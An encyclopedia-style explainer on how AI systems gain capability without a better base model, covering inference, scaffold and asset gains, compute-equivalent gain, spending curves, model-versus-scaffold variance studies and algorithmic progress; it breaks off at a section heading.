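# Non-model capability gains: how AI systems improve without a better base model

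## What counts as a gain outside the base model

Non-model capability gains are improvements in what an AI system can do that do not come from training a better underlying model. They come from letting the model compute for longer on each task, building a better program around it, or combining it with data, expertise or equipment that its developer never had. The term dates from 2026, but the practice is older. It matters to anyone who tests or regulates AI because a system can do more a year after its model's release even if the developer has not trained that model any further.

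OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a simple case. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games when the benchmark's official program ran it. That program discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's researchers changed both settings, keeping the reasoning from move to move and summarising long records instead of cutting them. The same model then scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text.

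OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since found the same pattern with a newer model, on games it does not fully publish. In its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting scores 62.7% with the standard program and 98.6% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Changing the program doesn't always improve results, though. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 programming tasks on two models, each in its vendor's own program and in a neutral one, and found no clear average difference for either model.

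### Training, inference and the program around the model

A language model is a network of simple processing units. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. In pre-training, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that it better predicts the next token, or word piece. Post-training then adjusts the same weights to prepare the model for use. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of people following instructions. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers, which are scored, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or from automatic checks of mathematical answers or code.

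Inference means running the finished model. It also uses computing power, and the amount grows with the number of tokens the model reads and writes. Many recent models write out intermediate working before they answer, which developers call reasoning or thinking, and users can often choose how much they do. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. A tool, such as a web browser or a calculator, lets that text affect something else. A scaffold, or harness, is the program that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and manages its memory. Both settings in the OpenAI case belong to the scaffold.

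Many engineers reserve "base model" for the network after pre-training alone. In discussions of non-model gains, it has to mean the model as its developer finished it, after pre-training and the usual post-training. Otherwise, the gains from turning a pre-trained network into an ordinary chatbot would count as non-model gains.

### Inference, systems and asset gain

The term "non-model gains" comes from *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They define these gains as capability improvements "that do not stem from pre-training or standard post-training techniques". They argue that safety measures tied to a model's own capabilities become less effective as more capability comes from elsewhere. They distinguish inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

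An inference gain is the improvement a system gets from using extra computation while it works on a task. One way to get it is to let a chatbot reason for ten minutes about a complicated timetable when it would normally reply in seconds. Another is to ask the same question twenty times and take the most common answer, which runs the computation in parallel instead of in one long chain.

Systems gain is the improvement that comes from what people build around or onto a finished model. Goemans and colleagues include tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds, teams of cooperating models, and fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) for a narrow use. For example, a chatbot that keeps adding up a shopping list wrongly improves when somebody connects it to a calculator. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on a model do not advance the frontier, but they cite Google DeepMind's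 Big Sleep as one that did. Big Sleep joined a model to a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a security flaw previously unknown to the software's makers.

Asset gain requires a scarce asset that the model's developers and testers did not have. A manufacturer that gives a model its confidential repair records, for example, may get diagnoses that no test by the developer could have produced. Goemans and colleagues have more consequential assets in mind, including stealth technology, undisclosed software vulnerabilities and data on non-public pathogens.

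The same secrecy makes asset gain very hard to measure, and its true size is for now a guess. To suggest how large it could be, they cite Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, for specialised data sets whose effect matched a thousandfold increase in training compute. This is weak support, because the effects of that size in the 2023 survey come from tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers and on human demonstrations and ratings. In both cases the company that made the model also did the tuning, so neither is an asset gain on the 2026 definition.

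The different kinds of gain usually act together. In late 2025 an outside firm, Poetiq, built a scaffold on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that checks and refines the model's answers in a loop. On ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the puzzle benchmark above, TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports scores of 31% for the model alone and 54% for the whole system. ARC Prize verified the 54% and put the cost at $30 a task, against $2.20 for the best ordinary commercial model at the time. The scaffold produced the improvement, but it seems to have done so partly by using much more computation.

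Even with clean data, it can be impossible to divide the credit for a gain between inference and the scaffold, because the split can depend on which is changed first. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its low effort setting in ARC Prize's standard scaffold. Raising the effort to the maximum adds 45 points, and then changing the scaffold adds another 36. If the scaffold is changed first, it adds 80.5 points, and raising the effort then adds less than one. Both orders end at 98.6%, and both splits are arithmetically correct. The ceiling at 100% explains part of the difference. More effort also doesn't always raise the score, since the model scored 35.2% in the standard scaffold with no reasoning at all, twice its score at low effort. Nor does a higher setting always cost more, since the maximum setting produced the cheapest runs in both scaffolds.

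Headline comparisons also often mix different kinds of gain. The chipmaker NVIDIA reported that its agent system AVO, running Claude Opus 5, completed every public ARC-AGI-3 game with a perfect score, while ARC Prize reports a score of about 30% for the model alone. NVIDIA warns that its run used a different reasoning setting, agent and test set-up, so the gap between the two scores does not measure AVO's contribution.

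Goemans and colleagues write that they "formalise the concept" of non-model gains, but they provide a verbal definition and a taxonomy, without an equation. To write an equation, they would have had to specify the scaffold and amount of reasoning against which a gain is measured. The OpenAI case shows why that baseline matters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning in view, but the official scaffold removed that reasoning. The rise from 13.3% to 38.3% can be described as a systems gain or as the removal of a handicap, and the definition gives no way to decide between the two.

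### Where training ends

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the hardest case. It is training, and by now standard training, so on the 2026 definition its benefits belong to the base model. Yet it pays off when the model reasons at length at run time, which is inference gain. Goemans and colleagues note the dependence themselves: extra inference did little for earlier models, and reinforcement learning is what made it worthwhile. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) expresses a similar relation as a formula:

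$$h_{\text{model}} = \gamma_1 \cdot h_{\text{base}} \cdot (1 + \gamma_2 \cdot h_{\text{reasoning}})$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ is the capability that comes from pre-training and from all post-training except the training for reasoning. The term $h_{\text{reasoning}}$ is the quality of the trained reasoning, and it drops to zero when the user switches thinking off. The two $\gamma$ terms set how much each part contributes. Because the parts multiply, the same improvement in reasoning adds more to a strong base than to a weak one. The formula's makers assumed this rather than measuring it directly, but the formula does show why these gains are hard to classify. With thinking on, the score reflects both the developer's changes to the weights and the compute the user adds at run time, and nobody can tell from the score how much each contributed. The meaning of "base" has also changed again, since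 this formula puts trained reasoning outside the base and Goemans and colleagues put it inside.

The same problem affects a much-quoted trend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, while earlier ones came largely from bigger models and training runs. Only part of this trend counts as non-model gains, because standard post-training is treated as a change to the model.

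Goemans and colleagues class narrow fine-tuning as a systems gain even though it changes the model's weights, so the boundary can't depend on whether the weights change. It doesn't depend on the amount of compute either. Davidson and colleagues estimate that tuning Google's PaLM model on scientific papers, to make it better at mathematics and science, took about 10% as much compute as pre-training it. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which taught GPT-3 to follow instructions of every sort, took about 0.3%. Under the 2026 definition, the PaLM project looks like a systems gain, while InstructGPT is standard post-training. The difference is whether the training is general or adapts the model to a particular use. Many real projects fall between the two, and whether "better at programming" is a narrow use is close to a matter of taste.

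What counts as standard also changes over time, so a list of non-model gains is accurate only for the year in which it is written. In 2022 researchers found that models solved more problems when the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. This was a prompting method, so in today's terms it was a systems gain. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they reply, and the benefit has moved into the base model.

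### Older and wider categories

Davidson and colleagues avoided most of these puzzles in 2023 by drawing the line earlier. Their "post-training enhancements" are techniques that improve a model after its initial development, by which they mean pre-training. They sort them into five types:

- tool use;
- prompting;
- scaffolding;
- solution choice, where the system generates several answers and selects one;
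- data, meaning more or better material for fine-tuning.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" counts instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as data enhancements. Every major developer now uses both methods, following InstructGPT. The paper also introduced the compute-equivalent gain, which measures an enhancement by how much training compute would have to increase to improve performance by the same amount.

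"Unhobbling" is a related but looser term. Leopold Aschenbrenner used it in 2024, in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, for changes that release a model's latent abilities, and he expected such changes to turn chatbots into agents. The changes listed in *Situational awareness summarized part 1* include step-by-step prompting, human feedback, web search, scaffolds, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and post-training improvements in general.

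| Technique | Non-model gain (Goemans and colleagues) | Post-training enhancement (Davidson and colleagues) | Unhobbling (Situational Awareness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, human feedback | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | No | Yes by its wording, though the practice came later | Yes, as a post-training improvement |
| Fine-tuning for a narrow use | Yes, systems gain | Yes | Not named |
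| Prompts, tools, scaffolds | Yes, systems gain | Yes | Yes |
| Longer reasoning, repeated attempts | Yes, inference gain | Yes | Step-by-step reasoning only |
| Restricted data, expertise, equipment | Yes, asset gain | No separate category | Not named |

Figures from one column can't be used in another. For example, one of the largest effects in the 2023 survey is InstructGPT's improvement on a test of instruction following, equivalent to increasing training compute more than 3,900 times. Under the 2026 definition, this isn't a non-model gain.

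### Embodiment, continual learning and diffusion

Goemans and colleagues add three sources that they expect to matter more in future. Embodiment gain comes from connecting a model to sensors and motors so that it can control a robot. Continual learning is a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after its release, typically through changes to its weights. Today's language models mostly lack this ability because training on new tasks tends to erode skill at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Diffusion effects arise when very many deployed AI systems interact, which may produce a "collective capability" that nobody could predict from a single model.

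Some of these additions fit the definition better than others. Physical hardware appears under both embodiment and restricted assets, and Davidson and colleagues had classed a chemistry agent that drove a liquid-handling robot as scaffolding. Diffusion fits worst, because its examples are serious hazards of wide use rather than new abilities of a system. One is a subtle flaw that spreads because everyone relies on the same few models, and the other is a cascade of failures through financial markets.

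Continual learning makes it harder to separate base-model gains from other gains. If the weights keep changing after release, there is no finished base model to measure a gain against, and it is unclear whether a month of learning on the job counts as narrow fine-tuning or as more general training. This problem already exists on a small scale. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly revises its attempt at a single task in response to feedback. The loop usually revises a program or an answer, but it can also revise a network's weights. Some of the networks that work this way have only seven million parameters and no pre-training, so they hardly have a base model.

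A system can also get worse while its weights stay frozen. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* uses 802 tasks to test agents whose scaffolds gain new tools, skills and specialist agents in stages. Some leading agents could no longer do tasks they had previously solved, simply because the scaffold had grown. In the worst case, adding specialist agents reduced performance on earlier tasks by 34.7%.

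## How such gains are measured against progress in training

Goemans and colleagues end their paper by calling for better metrics of non-model gains. These gains are hard to compare. If a scaffold adds ten points on one benchmark and a longer time limit adds four on another, the two figures have no common scale, and neither shows how the gain compares with what a newly trained model would bring. Researchers have tried converting gains into training compute, plotting scores against money spent, and running many models in many scaffolds to see whether scores vary more with the model or the scaffold.

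### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues chose training compute as their common currency because more of it tends to improve a model on most tasks at once. They calculate the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, in four steps:

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute $C$, with the enhancement.
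3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute that a model would need to reach $p^*$ without the enhancement.
4. Divide one by the other:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

The training should be compute-optimal throughout, meaning the developer chose the model's size and the amount of training text to get the most out of the compute. Otherwise the ratio partly reflects a badly planned training run.

Step 3 causes most of the trouble, since nobody trains a series of large models just to find the one that matches. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and worked from published results, which rarely contain an exact match. They usually looked for a small enhanced model $M_E$ that beats a larger unenhanced model $M_L$, and took the ratio of their training compute as a lower bound:

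$$P(M_E) > P(M_L) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{CEG} > \frac{C(M_L)}{C(M_E)}$$

Here $P$ is performance on the benchmark. The larger model performs worse than the enhanced model despite its extra training compute, so matching the enhanced model would take even more.

Toolformer is a good example. It is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights) that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. Its training took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no tools, took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. Toolformer scored higher than GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so on those benchmarks

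$$\text{CEG} > \frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{1.5 \times 10^{22}} \approx 20$$

The fine-tuning itself cost about 0.1% of the original training compute.

When a paper reports enough scores for unenhanced models of different sizes, a curve fitted to those scores can give a point estimate of the increase in training compute that would match an enhancement. One example is a verifier, a second model that picks the best of many candidate answers to a mathematics problem. Training the verifier on human checks of every reasoning step, instead of on final answers alone, raised the score by 8 points. Using about 200 times more pre-training compute had raised it by 20 points. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the better feedback had the same effect as multiplying pre-training compute by $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

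The lower bounds depend on the sizes in which companies happened to build their models. Two techniques in the survey have a gain of "more than 26" because 26 is the ratio between GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and a sibling's 6.7 billion. Google's PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the figures 9 and 67, the approximate ratios of the largest size to the other two, also recur. These bounds therefore don't show that a technique with a gain above 26 beats one with a gain above 9.

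### The 2023 estimates

In Davidson and colleagues' summary of the survey, the typical gain lies between 5 and 30 on relevant benchmarks. The one-time cost of preparing the model never exceeded about 10% of pre-training compute and was often below 0.1%. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because they describe GPT-3, PaLM and other models of that period. A selection shows how widely the gains and costs varied:

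| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Running cost, as multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on three kinds of question | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
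| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| An agent that searches a tree of possible actions (LATS) | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |
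| Fine-tuning on self-made, checked coding puzzles | More than 22 on a programming test | About 0.04% | 1 |

The one-time figures include only compute, not labour, which could be considerable. People had to label 800,000 reasoning steps for the step-by-step verifier. The summary also gives the largest increase in the compute needed to run the system as about 100 times, although the full paper lists 200 times for the ordinary verifier, which requires generating and then grading a hundred solutions.

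### Where the conversion breaks down

A model with a CEG of 20 on one task performs as well on that task as a model trained with 20 times the compute, but not necessarily on others. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on arithmetic because it had a calculator. It also had a translation tool but showed no significant improvement on translation, so its CEG there was 1. Extra training compute usually helps with all of these tasks and many others, while enhancements are often narrow. Some enhancements, such as step-by-step reasoning, are fairly general, but the CEG alone doesn't show which ones are.

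The figure also depends on which family of models is used for comparison. Toolformer and GPT-3 had different training data, so some of the difference between them may have nothing to do with tools. The problem is more serious for step-by-step prompting, whose roughly ninefold gain comes from PaLM. Google had trained the largest version of PaLM on too little text for its size, so the extra compute improved performance less than it should have, which made prompting look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a set of Anthropic models that had probably had better-balanced training, most of the gains fell to between 1.2 and 2. The new tasks were also less mathematical, so the drop isn't all due to PaLM, but it shows that a technique's measured gain can depend heavily on the models and tasks used.

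The ratio becomes meaningless when more training barely improves a benchmark score or even lowers it. On Aqua, one of the datasets in that second estimate, the bigger Anthropic model did worse than the smaller one without step-by-step reasoning, so the fitted line sloped downwards. The formula then produced a "gain" of 0.05, even though step-by-step reasoning improved the bigger model's score by more than ten points. When the line rises very slowly, the formula instead overstates the gain. For PaLM tuned on scientific papers and voting among many answers, a straight-line fit on a hard mathematics benchmark gave a CEG of 1,200,000. The survey describes some of these estimates as implausibly high.

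Compute-equivalent gain is least useful for scaffolds, one of the most important kinds of non-model gain, because many scaffolds have no unenhanced score to compare against. A language model alone can't operate laboratory equipment or play Minecraft, so no amount of extra training compute would let it match an agent that can. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for most scaffolds and proposed comparing agent designs with each other.

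Davidson and colleagues suspect that when two enhancements with gains of 5 and 10 both help with the same task, their combined gain is usually much lower than 50, though they had too little data to test this. The available data looks erratic. When the tuned PaLM model also used the vote among answers, its estimated gain rose from 5 to 6 on school mathematics, from 5 to 12 on science questions, and from 1,700 to 1,200,000 on the hard mathematics benchmark. In AlphaCode, a programming system, adding the last of six techniques lowered the share of problems solved from 12.4% to 12.2%.

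The survey's largest figure, InstructGPT's gain of more than 3,900, also comes from multiplying two gains, 30 from learning from human examples and 130 from learning from human ratings. Multiplying them is valid only if the first gain stays the same for models trained with 130 times more compute, and the models compared spanned only about a 130-fold range in total.

### Score as a function of spending

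The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) expresses an enhancement's benefit in terms of training compute, while the compute needed to run the enhancement is reported separately. This separation is awkward when the gain comes from the extra compute used at runtime. For example, a verifier that grades a hundred answers uses more compute to improve accuracy, and its CEG would be different if it graded ten or a thousand.

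The independent evaluator METR deals with this in a July 2026 note on metrics of agent ability by treating performance as a curve, $s(x)$, where $s$ is the score and $x$ is the spending. Spending can be money, tokens or time. Several familiar metrics are then different ways of reading the curve:

- the score at a fixed budget, $s(\bar{x})$, which is what most benchmarks report;
- the spending needed for a fixed score, $s^{-1}(\bar{s})$;
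- the return to spending, meaning how fast the score rises as the budget grows.

If the score levels off early as the budget grows, measuring it at any reasonable budget is enough, but if it keeps rising, the result depends as much on the budget the evaluator chose as on the system.

Which of two systems scores higher can depend on the budget, because their scores can rise at different rates as spending grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that system A scores $40 + 5\log_{10}x$ and system B scores $20 + 15\log_{10}x$, where $x$ is dollars per task. At $10 per task, A leads by 45 to 35. At $100 they tie at 50, and at $1,000 B leads by 65 to 55. Which system is cheaper also depends on the target score. A score of 45 costs $10 with A and about $46 with B, but a score of 60 costs $10,000 with A and about $464 with B.

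Now suppose that A and B are the same model in two different scaffolds. The systems gain from moving to scaffold B is minus 10 points on a $10 budget and plus 10 on a $1,000 budget. Inference gain, which is movement along one of the curves, also depends on the scaffold. Going from $10 to $1,000 adds 10 points in A and 30 in B. A claim that a scaffold "adds ten points" is therefore incomplete without a budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting ability as a function of computing time for much the same reason.

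The ranking of real models can change with how much they are allowed to write. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four models at seven output limits. On school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B led with 62.4%, against 48.6% for GPT-OSS 20B. GPT-OSS was narrowly ahead at 512 tokens, and at 4,096 it led all four models with about 95%.

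This reversal is harder to interpret than it looks, because Guedes de Souza and Panisson counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of tokens before giving it. A model that writes at length therefore does badly under a tight limit even if it reasons well. To check for this, they kept only the problems that all four models had finished. GPT-OSS still led at 4,096 tokens, but they don't report this check for LLaMA's lead at 256, where few answers would have remained. The reversal may therefore largely reflect a difference in wordiness. That difference would still matter to a user with a tight token limit, and Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider it equally legitimate to test whether a model can answer within the limit and whether it can answer given enough tokens.

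#### How to get the curve wrong

To measure how spending affects scores, an evaluator has to compare the same tasks under different budgets. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on bookkeeping tasks with budgets from $1 to $50 per task. Scores rose with the budget, but within any one budget they were lower on the tasks where a model spent more, presumably because harder tasks take more work and still fail more often. Comparing cheap and expensive runs within one budget would therefore wrongly suggest that spending more lowers scores.

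The curve can also change if the system knows its budget. As METR points out, a worker who expects to have a week plans differently from one who has a day, and nobody knows how large the effect is for AI agents. The accounting study found a hint of such an effect. Its scaffold displayed the remaining tokens at every step, and three models scored slightly higher with a visible limit of five million tokens than with no limit. Benchek and colleagues think the limit pushed the models to settle on an answer, while models without a limit kept exploring. If so, a model's score five million tokens into an unlimited run would differ from its score in a run it had planned for five million.

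#### Comparing agents with people

Scores on a curve have no natural unit, and METR's answer is to draw a second curve, $s_H(x)$, for people doing the same task. METR's better-known time horizon is a simple version of this comparison: it is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. It reduces each attempt to a pass or a fail and does not fully specify how much the system may spend. The newer "expenditure horizon" uses both curves:

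$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

This is the largest budget at which the agent, with curve $s_A$, does at least as well as people who spend the same amount.

METR (2026) measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500. Six agent runs started from a record of about 86 seconds, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The highest horizon corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.2% ($3,000 divided by $2,500), and anyone who wanted a larger one would have done better to hire a person.

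The agents fell behind at larger budgets because they could find only certain kinds of improvement. METR compares this to picking apples, where an agent quickly collects the fruit it can reach but doesn't grow taller when its budget doubles. For the same reason, a company can't double its gain by running a cost-effective agent twice.

Some of the apparent progress was noise. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to set new records, but when METR reran their final programs, it found no improvement over the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains. METR's scaffold was also inefficient, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though METR doubts that a more efficient one would have changed the horizons much.

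The expenditure horizon will be useful only for a time, because it assumes that returns diminish faster for agents than for people. Once an agent does better than people at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value. The agents in the runs also worked alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone.

### Dividing the variation between model and scaffold

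To test whether the model or the scaffold matters more at a fixed budget, an evaluator can run every model in every scaffold several times. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) did this with five open-weight models, five scaffolds and 107 medical tasks, repeating each combination three times for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks fall into four groups: clinical calculation, finding a fact in a long patient history, processing clinical data, and working through hospital websites.

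They write the average score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ on repeat $\sigma$ as a sum:

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

The overall average is $\mu$. The model's average differs from it by $\alpha_m$, and the scaffold's average differs from it by $\beta_h$. The interaction, $\gamma_{mh}$, is what remains for a particular pair after these terms, so it is large when a scaffold suits some models better than others. The last term, $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$, is the difference between repeats of the same pair.

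Squaring each kind of term and adding up over all runs gives four sums of squares: $SS_M$ for the model, $SS_H$ for the scaffold, $SS_{MH}$ for the interaction and $SS_E$ for the repeats. Because every model runs in every scaffold equally often, the four add up exactly to the total variation, $SS_T$. Wang and colleagues define the "harness share" as

$$\text{harness share} = \frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{SS_T}$$

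An invented example shows how this works, and why the result needs careful handling. Suppose there are two models and two scaffolds, with one run of each pair and these scores:

| Invented scores | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 50 |
| Newer model | 60 | 70 |

If an elaborate scaffold adds 30 points to an older model's score and 10 to a newer model's, someone who tests only one of them will report a gain that is correct for that model but not for the other. The average gain of 20 points is wrong for both.

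The overall average is 50. The model averages are 15 points above and below it, the scaffold averages are 10 points above and below it, and the interaction is 5 points in each cell. Squaring these differences and adding them up over the four cells gives 900 for the models, 400 for the scaffolds and 100 for the interaction. The harness share includes both the scaffolds and the interaction, so it is 500 out of 1,400, or 36%.

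Replacing the newer model with a close rival of the older one, which scores 30 in the plain scaffold and 60 in the elaborate one, raises the harness share to 90%. The scaffolds are the same and the older model still gains 30 points, but the two models are now so alike that they account for little of the variation. The share therefore depends on how much the chosen models differ, as well as on how much the scaffolds affect scores.

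#### What the medical study found

Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for another 12%, and differences between repeats for 18%. The harness share, which is the scaffold plus the interaction, was therefore about a quarter, but it rose to 40% on finding facts in patient histories. On clinical data processing, where nearly every run failed, the differences between repeats were slightly larger than the differences between models, so comparing single runs of each model-scaffold pair would have been close to useless.

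These results depend on which models are compared, as the invented example suggests. Wang and colleagues also compute the ratio of how much scores vary across scaffolds for a given model to how much they vary across models in a given scaffold. On the patient-history tasks, this ratio was 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with only the three main ones, so leaving out two models made the scaffold look more important than the model. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a ratio of 7.8 that Zhang and colleagues found on software tasks, using three frontier models and three configurations of one scaffold. Frontier models often have similar scores, which would raise the ratio, but the tasks and scaffolds also differed between the two studies.

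The 12% also doesn't measure how much scaffolds contribute to ability, because the study compared scaffolds only with each other. All five, including Claude Code and Codex, were working products that could call tools and keep a history. A model with no scaffold couldn't have done most of the tasks, and the figures don't include that gap.

Much of the scaffolds' effect was on whether the agent gave an answer at all. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the same model's answer rate differed by as much as 54 percentage points between scaffolds. When Wang and colleagues compared scores only on questions that a model had answered in every scaffold, the scores differed by just 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. The gains therefore seem to come more from getting the model to answer than from better medical reasoning, although a hospital would care about both.

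The interaction between model and scaffold also has identifiable causes. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. Removing its planning tool cut GPT-OSS-120B's score on the hospital websites by 18 points, apparently because the model gave up much sooner. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored the same with or without the tool, so no single estimate of the tool's value would have been right for both models.

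### Algorithmic progress in training

Researchers also use training compute to measure algorithmic progress, so it is easy to confuse with the CEG. The research institute Epoch AI defines algorithmic progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, due to better algorithms or data. It is usually expressed as a factor per year. If the compute needed falls tenfold in a year, a developer can train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute or use the same compute to train a better one.

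To benefit from algorithmic progress, somebody has to train a new model. A non-model gain needs no new model, so people other than the developer can often obtain it. The CEG is also a one-off factor for a particular enhancement, not a rate. The two can still share a scale, because an enhancement with a gain of $G$ is worth as much as

$$\frac{\log G}{\log r}$$

years of algorithmic progress at a rate of $r$ per year. Epoch AI's author puts the rate at about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. At 10 a year, an enhancement with a CEG of 5 is worth about eight months. At the ends of that range, it is worth anything from five months to more than two years, and this is before any doubts about the CEG itself.

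Other estimates vary just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10, with individual cases ranging from 2 to 400, and describes the method as quite unreliable. It also measures progress as the rise in capability at a fixed training budget, and those results also vary very widely.

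Some of the spread arises because gains change with scale, which is also the problem with the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) applies the CEG to training methods themselves. Among other things, it compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extending the trend to $10^{23}$ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but the experiments stopped at least five orders of magnitude short of that. If the trend holds, much of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas between 2017 and 2023 came from using a couple of old ones at ever larger scale.

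In practice, measurements of algorithmic progress can also include non-model gains. Epoch AI illustrates algorithmic progress by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-OSS 20B, which took about the same compute to train and does much better on a broad test of knowledge. But GPT-OSS reasons before it answers and GPT-3 did not, so part of the improvement probably comes from extra computation when the model is used rather than from better training.

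Combining all the sources of progress is harder still. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies three yearly factors: about 4.5 for growth in training compute, 3 for more efficient pre-training methods, and 3 for post-training enhancements, the last being an informal estimate from Anthropic. It concludes that the best models improve as if training compute were growing more than 30 times a year. The last factor doesn't measure non-model gains in the 2026 sense, since "post-training enhancements" normally include standard post-training. The multiplication also assumes that enhancements are worth the same factor at every scale of training, which Davidson and colleagues had specifically declined to assume.

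## Three views of where capability comes from

All sides agree that a better scaffold or a longer run can raise a score. They disagree about how much such gains matter compared with training, and about whether a model has a capability of its own that can be measured. Some researchers think training decides nearly everything, and that all other techniques are ways of using what training produced. Goemans and colleagues think gains outside the model matter more and more. Others think capability belongs only to a particular combination of model, scaffold and budget.

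### Training decides

The case for training begins with the scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best known of them, which CoRecursive, a podcast about software, uses to explain why adding more chips worked so well. A language model's loss, its average error in predicting new text, falls as a power law in training compute, in the amount of data and in the number of parameters. For compute $C$ the law has the form

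$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b}$$

where researchers estimate the constants $a$ and $b$ from training runs. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. A developer can therefore fit the curve to cheap runs and predict roughly how an expensive one will turn out. Goemans and colleagues see similar laws emerging for inference, but they accept that systems gains are harder to extrapolate.

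Supporters of this view think that later techniques mostly draw on what the model gained in pre-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) divides the work similarly: pre-training gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the scaffold lets the model apply it. On this account, a scaffold can't apply what the model never learned. Web search is an exception for facts, though the model still has to know what to do with the facts it finds.

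Training gains also tend to be more general than enhancements such as Toolformer's calculator. Many non-model gains themselves depend on training, as longer reasoning depends on reinforcement learning. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known systems gains, including Big Sleep and some widely cited agent frameworks from 2023, came from models at or near the frontier. If scaffolds become dangerous only with the best models, the developers of those models are still the right people to regulate.

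That last piece of evidence is subject to selection bias. People who build ambitious scaffolds usually pick the best model available, so the famous successes would mostly involve frontier models even if scaffolds helped weaker models just as much.

### OpenAI's record of pre-training loss

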